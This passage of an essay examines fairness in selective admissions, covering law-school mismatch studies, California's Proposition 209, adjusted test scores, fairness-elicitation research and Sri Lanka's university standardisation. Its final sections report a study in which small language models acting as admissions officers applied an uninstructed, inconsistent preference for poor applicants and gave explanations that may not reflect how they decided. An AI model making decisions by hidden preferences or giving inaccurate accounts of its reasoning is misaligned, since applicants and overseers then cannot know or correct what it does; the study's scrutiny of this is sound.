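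Sander assumed, based on applications in 2001, that only 14 percent of black students would lose their places. Chambers and colleagues applied the same method to other years and found that the loss depended on how many other people applied. Offers to black applicants would have fallen by 9 percent in 1997, when fewer people applied, but by 32.5 percent in 2004. If the number of students fell as much as the number of offers, the success rate in 2004 would have had to rise from 57 to about 84 percent to keep the number of new black lawyers the same. That is slightly above the rate for the white students of 1991.

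In *A Reply to Critics*, Sander (2005) wrote that nobody disputed a central finding that the gap between black and white students in graduation and bar passage was more than twice as large as their entering credentials could explain.

Rothstein and Yoon (2008), in *Mismatch in Law School*, explain why researchers kept reaching opposite conclusions from the same data. Their model is roughly

outcome = recorded credentials + unrecorded credentials + race + θ × selectivity + luck

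where θ is the effect of attending a more selective school, and each other factor has its own weight. Mismatch means that θ is negative for students with weak preparation. No available comparison isolates it.

| Students compared | Source of error | Effect on the estimate of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Same race and credentials, different schools | Selective schools choose people with strengths missing from the data | Too low |
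| Black and white students with the same credentials | Other causes of racial gaps count as mismatch | Probably too high |
| Higher and lower grades at the same school | Grades also reflect ability | Too high, perhaps by a lot |

Sander relied heavily on the comparison of grades, and the critics used the comparison between schools. Rothstein and Yoon used the comparisons in the first two rows of the table, expecting the true effect to lie between the two estimates. They found no sign of mismatch among black students in the top four fifths of all law students by credentials, even with the method that should exaggerate it. Black students in the bottom fifth graduated and passed the bar less often than white students with the same credentials. But many applicants with such weak credentials get no offers, so the white students who do get in may have unusual strengths that the data don't capture,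 which leaves the evidence for this fifth largely inconclusive.

In *Mismatch and Bar Passage*, Sander and Robert Steinbuch use better data than earlier research did, from fewer schools, and find a larger effect. Their records come from three law schools, which are too few to settle the dispute for the whole profession. In one of their comparisons, reported by the ABA Journal, 51 percent of students at the selective law school at Davis passed the bar on their first attempt, compared with 79 percent of students with entrance scores in the same range at a less selective school in Little Rock. The two states set different pass marks, so mismatch may not explain the whole difference. Sander estimates that mismatch accounts for two thirds to three quarters of the gap between black and white graduates. Sherrod Thaxton raised six criticisms of the analysis, including how it models the effect of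 race, and Sander (2023) answered each of them in *A Response to Thaxton*.

California's ban on racial preferences, Proposition 209, allows a stronger test for undergraduates. Before it took effect in 1998, Berkeley guaranteed admission to most applicants with at least about 7,150 points on an 8,000-point index of grades and test scores. For underrepresented minorities, the threshold was about 6,500. Minority applicants with scores between 6,000 and 7,100 were 80 percentage points more likely to be admitted than others with the same score.

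Bleemer (2021), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, followed everyone who applied to the University of California as a freshman between 1994 and 2002, including those who went elsewhere. The method compares changes:

effect of the ban = change for minority applicants − change for similar white and Asian applicants

Minority applicants moved to less selective colleges, as the hypothesis says they should for their own good. But their results got worse:

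- Among those in the lowest quarter by index score, the share earning a bachelor's degree fell by 4.3 percentage points.
- Across all minority applicants, the share earning degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics fell by 1.0 points, and the share earning graduate degrees by 1.3.
- Average wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by 5 percent. Hispanic applicants account for the fall, and Bleemer finds no evidence of one among black applicants.

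These averages include many people whose college did not change, so the effect on those whose college did change was probably much larger. Minority students' grades and persistence in science courses did not improve after the ban either. The university also received about 250 fewer applications a year from black students and 900 fewer from Hispanic students, and it would probably have admitted nearly 80 percent of these missing applicants to at least one campus.

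White and Asian students just below Berkeley's admissions cutoff did about as well at other universities as those just above it did at Berkeley, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out some benefit from admission. Bleemer concludes that minority students gained more from admissions preferences than other students lost.

An earlier study, *Affirmative action and university fit*, by Peter Arcidiacono and colleagues, offers evidence for the opposite view. Minority graduation rates within the university rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban, and the study attributes 18 percent of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. The two findings are compatible. A university's graduation rate can rise because weaker students no longer enrol, even if those students do worse elsewhere. Bleemer's measure is better for judging whether the preferences harmed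 their beneficiaries, because it includes the students who went elsewhere.

The evidence therefore counts against mismatch as a general objection, though it does not rule out that very large preferences harm some of the weakest law students. Even if they do, a school could tell Jo how often students with her record pass the bar and let her decide whether to enroll. If the school instead refused her a place for her own good, it would be assuming that it knows her interests better than she does.

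### Repairing the causes earlier

The last objection comes from people who agree that disadvantage is unjust but think eighteen is too late to correct it. By then, poor schooling has already affected what people can do. Extra points don't teach applicants mathematics, and they help only those near the cutoff. Money for early education could also help people far below the cutoff.

This seems right about priorities, and the warrior society example supports it, but it is an incomplete reason to leave scores alone. A child who enters a better school at five will not apply to college for thirteen years, so early repair does nothing for Jo. A college also controls its own admissions rule but usually has little control over primary schools. The two policies would compete only if they drew on the same money or political support.

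If repairing disadvantage early works, a college should need to add fewer points to make up for lost schooling, and it can check this by remeasuring the gap every few years. If the gap is still 100 points after a decade of bonuses, the admissions policy is not fixing the schools, but the college still has to decide what to do about that year's applicants.

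## Whether an adjusted metric is honest, and whose agreement it records

A college can have a good reason to prefer Jo and still mislead people about what it did. Dwork and colleagues allow a similarity metric to record the truth, society's best agreed approximation to it, or something the selector made up. Facts about the applicants can prove a metric wrong if it is meant to capture the truth, but not if a college invented it to get a more diverse class. Agreement on a metric doesn't make it true either, because a whole society can agree on something false.

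People who see only a score can't tell what decisions went into it. If an admissions officer says "we have decided to treat Jo's 1160 as a 1260", a listener can ask who decided and why. But once the officer enters 1260 as her SAT score, anyone who opens the file later will take it for a test result. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives a real example from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Its documentation calls this kind of scoring "an objective method", but the tool counts a new arrest as a new crime, so the scores depend partly on where the police choose to make arrests.

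One way to tell whether a figure is a measurement or a decision is to ask whether the people who produced it would still defend it if it did not affect who was admitted. Suppose a college believes that the test understates the ability of B applicants by 40 points. Allowing for noise, it should count Jo's 1160 as about 1193. It would have the same reason to add those 33 points when choosing a mathematics course for her, or when reading the file of a B applicant who scored 700 and has no chance of admission.

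A bonus of 130 points, chosen to equalise pass rates at a cutoff of 1250, fails this test. The same aim would require 160 points at a cutoff of 1400, but a college's greater selectivity is no reason to think the exam's error has grown. If no places were at stake, the college would have no reason to say that Jo had scored 1290.

A preference that fails the test may still be a good one, but the college should call it a preference. The test also relies on sincere answers, so it is safer to watch what the college does. If it uses adjusted scores to choose its students and raw scores to decide which of them need tutoring, it probably doesn't believe the adjusted ones.

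### What the rejected applicant does not know

The honesty objection is that an undisclosed adjustment misleads the people it disadvantages. Suppose the college adds 100 points to B's scores, fills its 178 places, and announces that everyone it admitted had at least 1282. An A applicant with 1270 will conclude that 178 people did better on the test, although 46 of them had raw scores below 1250. Because the announcement doesn't reveal the adjustment, the rejected applicant has no reason to ask for a justification, complain to a regulator or campaign against the rule.

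This wrong is separate from losing the place. It would remain even if integration or compensation fully justified the bonus. The college could avoid it without changing any decision, by announcing that it had accepted B applicants with scores of 1182 or more. Jacobs and Wallach make a related complaint that when fairness researchers argue about values in mathematical terms, they make the argument "less accessible to the stakeholders" whom the result will affect.

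### Raw scores also rest on choices

Defenders of adjustment reply that raw scores also depend on decisions. Jacobs and Wallach explain that measuring something that can't be observed directly, such as readiness for college, requires choosing what to observe and assuming how it relates to the thing of interest. Even measuring height requires deciding whether to include shoes and hair, and sitting height may be more useful for someone who uses a wheelchair.

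These choices can do harm even when nobody adjusts anything. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programmes that gave extra care to the patients with the greatest needs and estimated those needs from the cost of past care. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Only 18 percent of the patients selected by one model that estimated needs this way were Black.

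The SAT total gives equal weight to mathematics and to reading and writing, a familiar weighting that somebody chose. Suppose one applicant has 700 in mathematics and 540 in the other section, and another has 560 and 690. Their totals are 1240 and 1250, so only the second reaches the cutoff. If the college gave mathematics 60 percent of the weight and kept the same scale, their totals would be 1272 and 1224, and only the first would reach it. An engineering school might well prefer those weights.

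So the reply refutes the idea that an adjustment spoils a number that was neutral before. But some metrics are still better than others. Otherwise a college could defend matching B's strongest applicants with A's weakest. Among the checks Jacobs and Wallach list are whether a measure gives similar results when repeated, covers what it is meant to cover, agrees with sound measures of the same thing, and predicts what it ought to predict. They stress that validity is always a matter of degree. In one of their examples, a statistical model of teaching quality gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. People made choices in designing that model, as they do with any exam, but few exams are that unstable.

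Jacobs and Wallach's last check is harder to accept as a test of accuracy. Following the psychologist Samuel Messick, they count the social consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. On that view, a college could call the 130-point bonus more valid because it leads to a fairer class, which is the confusion behind the honesty objection. It seems clearer for the college to say that the raw score is accurate but that it doesn't want to select by raw scores alone. Even if consequences are judged separately from accuracy, the college can still follow their practical advice not to use a measure where its consequences would compromise values that people want to uphold.

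The reply also doesn't address the charge of concealment. The College Board publishes how it combines the two sections and combines them the same way for everyone. A college that adjusts scores openly can say something similar, but one that adjusts them in secret can't justify the secrecy by pointing out that test designers make choices.

### Who has to agree

Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator would typically impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation would propose one. Jacobs and Wallach object to the phrase "as agreed upon by society" because it makes agreement sound easier than it is. People disagree about what it means for two applicants to be similar, not just about how to measure it. Dwork seems to have come to a similar view, telling Quanta Magazine that she doubted humans could agree on which people should be treated similarly.

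No expert, advocacy group or regulator can settle the question alone. An expert in testing can estimate how far the SAT understates B's ability, but has no special authority on how many places B should get. An advocacy group may notice harms that others miss, but Students for Fair Admissions and a civil rights organisation would give the same college very different metrics. A regulator can choose between those metrics, but if it answers to an elected government, it will protect a minority only as well as that government wants it to.

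Polls give a college little guidance. In a 2016 Gallup poll, about six in ten Americans said that race should play no part in admissions, and about six in ten said that a family's economic circumstances should count. In the spring of 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent disapproved of selective colleges considering race and 33 percent approved, while 63 percent in an AP-NORC poll said that the Supreme Court should not stop colleges from considering race. A person can disapprove of a practice without wanting a court to ban it, so the two results are compatible, but a college could quote whichever poll suited it. Support for considering income also leaves open how large the adjustment should be, whether 20 points or 200.

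Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) argue in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* that people often can't define fairness but can recognise unfairness, so they ask about particular cases instead. They showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether a fair prediction would treat both defendants the same. They then trained a program to predict reoffending as accurately as possible while keeping its predictions consistent with one student's answers.

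How much accuracy the program lost when made fairer varied greatly from student to student. With no fairness rules, it was wrong about 32 percent of the time. For some students, making it fairer reduced accuracy as much as replacing some of its predictions with coin tosses, while for others accuracy fell very little. The loss was generally larger for students who had asked for more equal treatment. But even among those who had marked about 16 pairs, the error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points at one setting. Some of this variation may come from the pairs that each student happened to see. Jung and colleagues also point out that the students were not people affected by the tool.

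A smaller study gives a cleaner comparison because all its participants judged the same 200 defendants. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, analysed the answers of 20 Americans who had served on juries. For each defendant, the former jurors estimated the likelihood of reoffending and said whether the defendant should get bail. The table shows how often they favoured bail.

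| Rater's own estimate that the defendant will reoffend | Average | Strictest rater | Most lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

The raters agreed about the safest defendants and very little else. Each row groups defendants by the rater's own estimate, so the raters differ mostly in how much risk they would accept rather than in who they think is risky, although "likely" may mean different things to different people. Two admissions officers could disagree in the same way. If both think Jo's readiness is about 1144 but only one would admit her, more evidence about the test would not resolve their disagreement.

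What people judge to be fair might also depend on how they are asked. Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, have built a tool that lets people set risk thresholds and see how different measures of fairness trade off. Their research aims partly to learn whether the design of such a tool affects what people consider fair.

### An average that nobody holds

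Lahoti and colleagues treat individual judgements as noisy and suggest that combining many of them would help. That works when people make random errors about the same thing, but works badly when they hold different principles.

Suppose Ana, Tom and Mia sit on a panel that decides how many points to add for three applicants, all with raw scores of 1160. Jo is in group B and went to a poor school, Kit is in group B and went to a good one, and Sam is in group A and went to a poor one. Ana trusts the test and would add nothing. Tom would add 150 points for a poor school, regardless of group. Mia would add 120 points for everyone in group B.

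| | Jo | Kit | Sam | Who reaches 1250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| Tom | 150 | 0 | 150 | Jo and Sam |
| Mia | 120 | 120 | 0 | Jo and Kit |
| Average | 90 | 40 | 50 | Jo |

The average admits only Jo, a result all three panel members think is wrong. Voting on each applicant gives the same result, because Jo gets two votes and the others get one each. In effect, the panel requires an applicant both to belong to B and to have gone to a poor school, a rule none of its members proposed.

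The panel might accept this compromise even though none of its members would have chosen it. The college should then call it a compromise, because it would be false to say that the metric records what the panel believes about who is similar to whom.

Ilvento would rather have the panel discuss strong disagreements, perhaps with outsiders. She calls disagreement between judges "a feature, not a bug" and would worry about a system that never produced any. An argument about Kit and Sam has the advantage of being about particular people. Tom might persuade Mia that Kit needs no help, or learn from her about another obstacle Kit faced. If they still disagree, somebody has to decide, and the result is that person's decision rather than society's view.

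### Sri Lanka's university marks

Sri Lanka shows what can happen when a majority decides who is disadvantaged. Most Sri Lankans are Sinhalese. In 1971, about 11 percent were Sri Lankan Tamils and 9 percent Indian Tamils. In 1969–70, Tamils took nearly half of the university places in medicine and engineering. DeVotta (2022) explains in *Standardization and ethnocracy in Sri Lanka* that American missionaries had founded excellent schools in the northern district of Jaffna, where there were few other ways to get ahead because of the dry climate.

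By 1971, the government had introduced a policy called standardisation, which set different minimum marks depending on the language of the exam. For medicine, applicants needed 229 marks if they took the exam in Sinhala and 250 if they took it in Tamil. For arts courses, they needed 187 in Sinhala and 170 in Tamil. In the terms used earlier, this was a bonus for one language group or the other, depending on the subject. According to M. Y. M. Siddeek, writing in Colombo Telegraph, the aim was to admit each language group in proportion to the number of its members who had taken the exam, which is a form of statistical parity.

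The government changed the rule repeatedly. It added district quotas in 1974, allocated all places by district in 1975, and went back to raw marks for 70 percent of places in 1976. DeVotta reports the number of Tamils who got in:

| Year | Tamils in medicine | Share | Tamils in engineering | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | 112 | 49% | 72 | 48% |
| 1971–72 | 87 | 39% | 95 | 35% |
| 1973 | 94 | 37% | 67 | 24% |
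| 1975 | 43 | 17% | 41 | 14% |
| 1977 | 67 | 28% | 55 | 19% |

The number of Tamils at university barely changed, from 491 in 1969–70 to 479 in 1975, because more of them entered arts courses. But they lost places in the professions they most wanted to join. In medicine, most of the fall came after 1973, when places began to depend on district as well as language. Under the full district system, Jaffna got about 5.5 percent of places.

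The officials behind the language rule said the gap in marks must come from "differences in equipment, teaching or marking". Each would need a different remedy. If Tamil examiners had marked too generously, as some Sinhalese alleged, the government could have had a sample of scripts re-marked. DeVotta says the accusation proved false. If the cause was equipment and teaching, the extra marks should have gone to students from badly equipped schools. Few students outside Colombo and Jaffna could study science at all. But the language rule set a lower threshold for a Sinhalese student at one of Colombo's best schools than for a Tamil student from a poor district in the east.

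People still argue about who was disadvantaged. Siddeek writes that the language rule "obviously decreased" the share of university students who had taken the exam in Tamil. A column in the Sunday Observer (2011) says that the policy was well-meaning and benefited rural Tamil children, but was "utterly insensitive" to those who lost out. The historian Nira Wickramasinghe describes the effects of the 1970s policies as "double edged" and says that one of their purposes was social justice for groups that had lagged behind.

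DeVotta sees a deliberate attempt to limit the number of Tamil students. The state had made Sinhala the only official language in 1956, and by 1970 the Tamil share of the bureaucracy had fallen from 30 percent to 5 percent. That history makes it hard to believe that the language rule was meant only to correct for unequal schools. The district quotas are easier to defend, although they treated a poor student in Jaffna as advantaged because the district had good schools.

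The adjustment also changed records that others relied on. According to DeVotta, officials lowered Tamil students' marks in some subjects, and the worse exam grades hurt them with employers as well as universities. In *Standardisation*, Hoole, a Tamil engineering professor, describes a faculty meeting in the late 1990s at which someone praised a Sinhalese scientist's A grades. A Tamil colleague from the scientist's year dismissed them as "All standardized A's". The scientist may have earned every A on raw marks, but colleagues could no longer tell that from the grades.

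Standardisation had society's agreement, if that means the majority's agreement. A new government dropped the policy after the 1977 election, as it had promised. When it became clear that more Tamils would get into university, Sinhalese students protested, and the government admitted everyone who qualified under either the raw or the adjusted marks. DeVotta doubts that standardisation caused the civil war that broke out in 1983, since young Tamils were already discussing a separate state, but thinks the policy strengthened their case. The district quotas have remained in place since the war ended. Many of the Tamils most likely to win places on marks alone fled abroad, and students from Jaffna now often get into university because of the quotas.

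### A preference that nobody wrote down

In Sri Lanka, people could at least read the minimum marks and object to them, but when a language model assesses applicants, there may be no formula to read. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four small, openly available models act as admissions officers at 60 American colleges. The models read up to 30,000 invented applications and answered only "admit" or "reject". The instructions didn't ask them to favour poor applicants.

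They did so anyway. Among applicants with similar academic records, those who qualified for an application fee waiver had between 1.9 and 5.9 times the odds of admission when the instructions left out the college's exact acceptance rate. Applicants whose parents had not been to college also had an advantage. Moving up one quintile in academic performance multiplied the odds by between 2.5 and 3.8, so a fee waiver was worth roughly half a quintile to two quintiles. The same kind of conversion is used to express a college's past preferences in SAT points.

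The models did not treat disadvantage consistently. They slightly favoured applicants from richer postcodes and private schools, but strongly favoured those with fee waivers. Stating the college's acceptance rate in the instructions increased the advantage of a fee waiver in two models and reduced it in a third. At moderately selective colleges, the same change cut the admission rate of Google's Gemma 2 from 74 to 33 percent.

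Asking the models for reasons doesn't make the adjustment much clearer. The study's abstract states that explanations amplified the preference, but its regressions mostly show smaller effects of fee waivers and parental education when the models had to explain their answers. Nghiem and colleagues also warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, and the applications contained no essays, so the figures are weak evidence of what a system in use today would do. The problem of responsibility doesn't depend on the figures, though. A college that used such a model would apply a preference that nobody at the college had chosen, and a new version of the model or an extra sentence in its instructions could change the size of that preference. The college would have to estimate the preference from the model's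 results, as researchers do with past human decisions, before using the model on real applicants and again after every update.

### Publishing the metric

Dwork and colleagues want metrics to be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. In the Quanta interview, Dwork called for "sunshine", meaning that people should have the right to argue about a metric and influence how it changes, and did not expect anyone to get it right at first. Making a rule public answers the honesty objection but doesn't make the rule fair. Tamil applicants could see the minimum marks and still lacked the votes to change them. Openness can also be used against a college, as when the Justice Department used candid remarks by officials at the Davis medical school against the school. Colleges will explain their preferences less if the law punishes them more for explaining a preference than for having one.

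A college could start by keeping raw and adjusted scores side by side. This would stop a mathematics department from mistaking 1260 for Jo's test result, and it would have protected the Sinhalese scientist from his colleague's remark. The college shouldn't publish Jo's scores, but it can give them to her and to anyone who must rely on them. It can also publish averages and cutoffs for each group. Some readers would use those figures to belittle B's students, but those readers would probably guess at the gap anyway.

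Stating the purpose matters more, because it determines what evidence can count against the rule. A college that adds 40 points for test error and 60 for poor schooling should list the two separately. If later grades show no test error, it has to drop the 40 points or find another reason for them. Sri Lanka's officials gave equipment, teaching and marking as one combined reason, so disproving the charge against the examiners did not overturn the rule.

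A college can also test how much its choice of bonus matters before settling on one. With 178 places and 1,000 applicants from each group, it could compare every bonus from 0 to 130 points:

| | Same result at every bonus | Result depends on the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95 admitted, 841 rejected | 64 applicants, with scores from about 1250 to 1297 |
| Group B | 19 admitted, 917 rejected | 64 applicants, with scores from about 1167 to 1250 |

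The whole argument over the bonus concerns 64 places and 128 applicants. Jo isn't among them, since even a bonus of 130 would leave her about 7 points short. Publishing a table like this would show applicants how much is at stake, and would make it harder for the college to try one bonus after another in private until the class looked right. The table can't show which bonus is best. A college could bias it by leaving out alternatives its critics prefer, so the critics should be able to propose some.

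The last safeguard is a review date. Schools improve, applicant pools change, and the people who benefit from a rule have a reason to defend it after its justification has gone. DeVotta describes this happening in Sri Lanka, where the number of districts classed as educationally disadvantaged rose from 13 in 1979 to 16 of the country's 25 in 1991. Frequent review is not enough by itself, since Sri Lanka's government changed its rule almost every year in the mid-1970s, largely in response to political pressure. A college should therefore decide in advance what result would lead it to change the bonus. For example, it might announce that in five years it will compare A and B students who had raw scores near 1160, and will drop the 40 points for test error unless the B students have done better.
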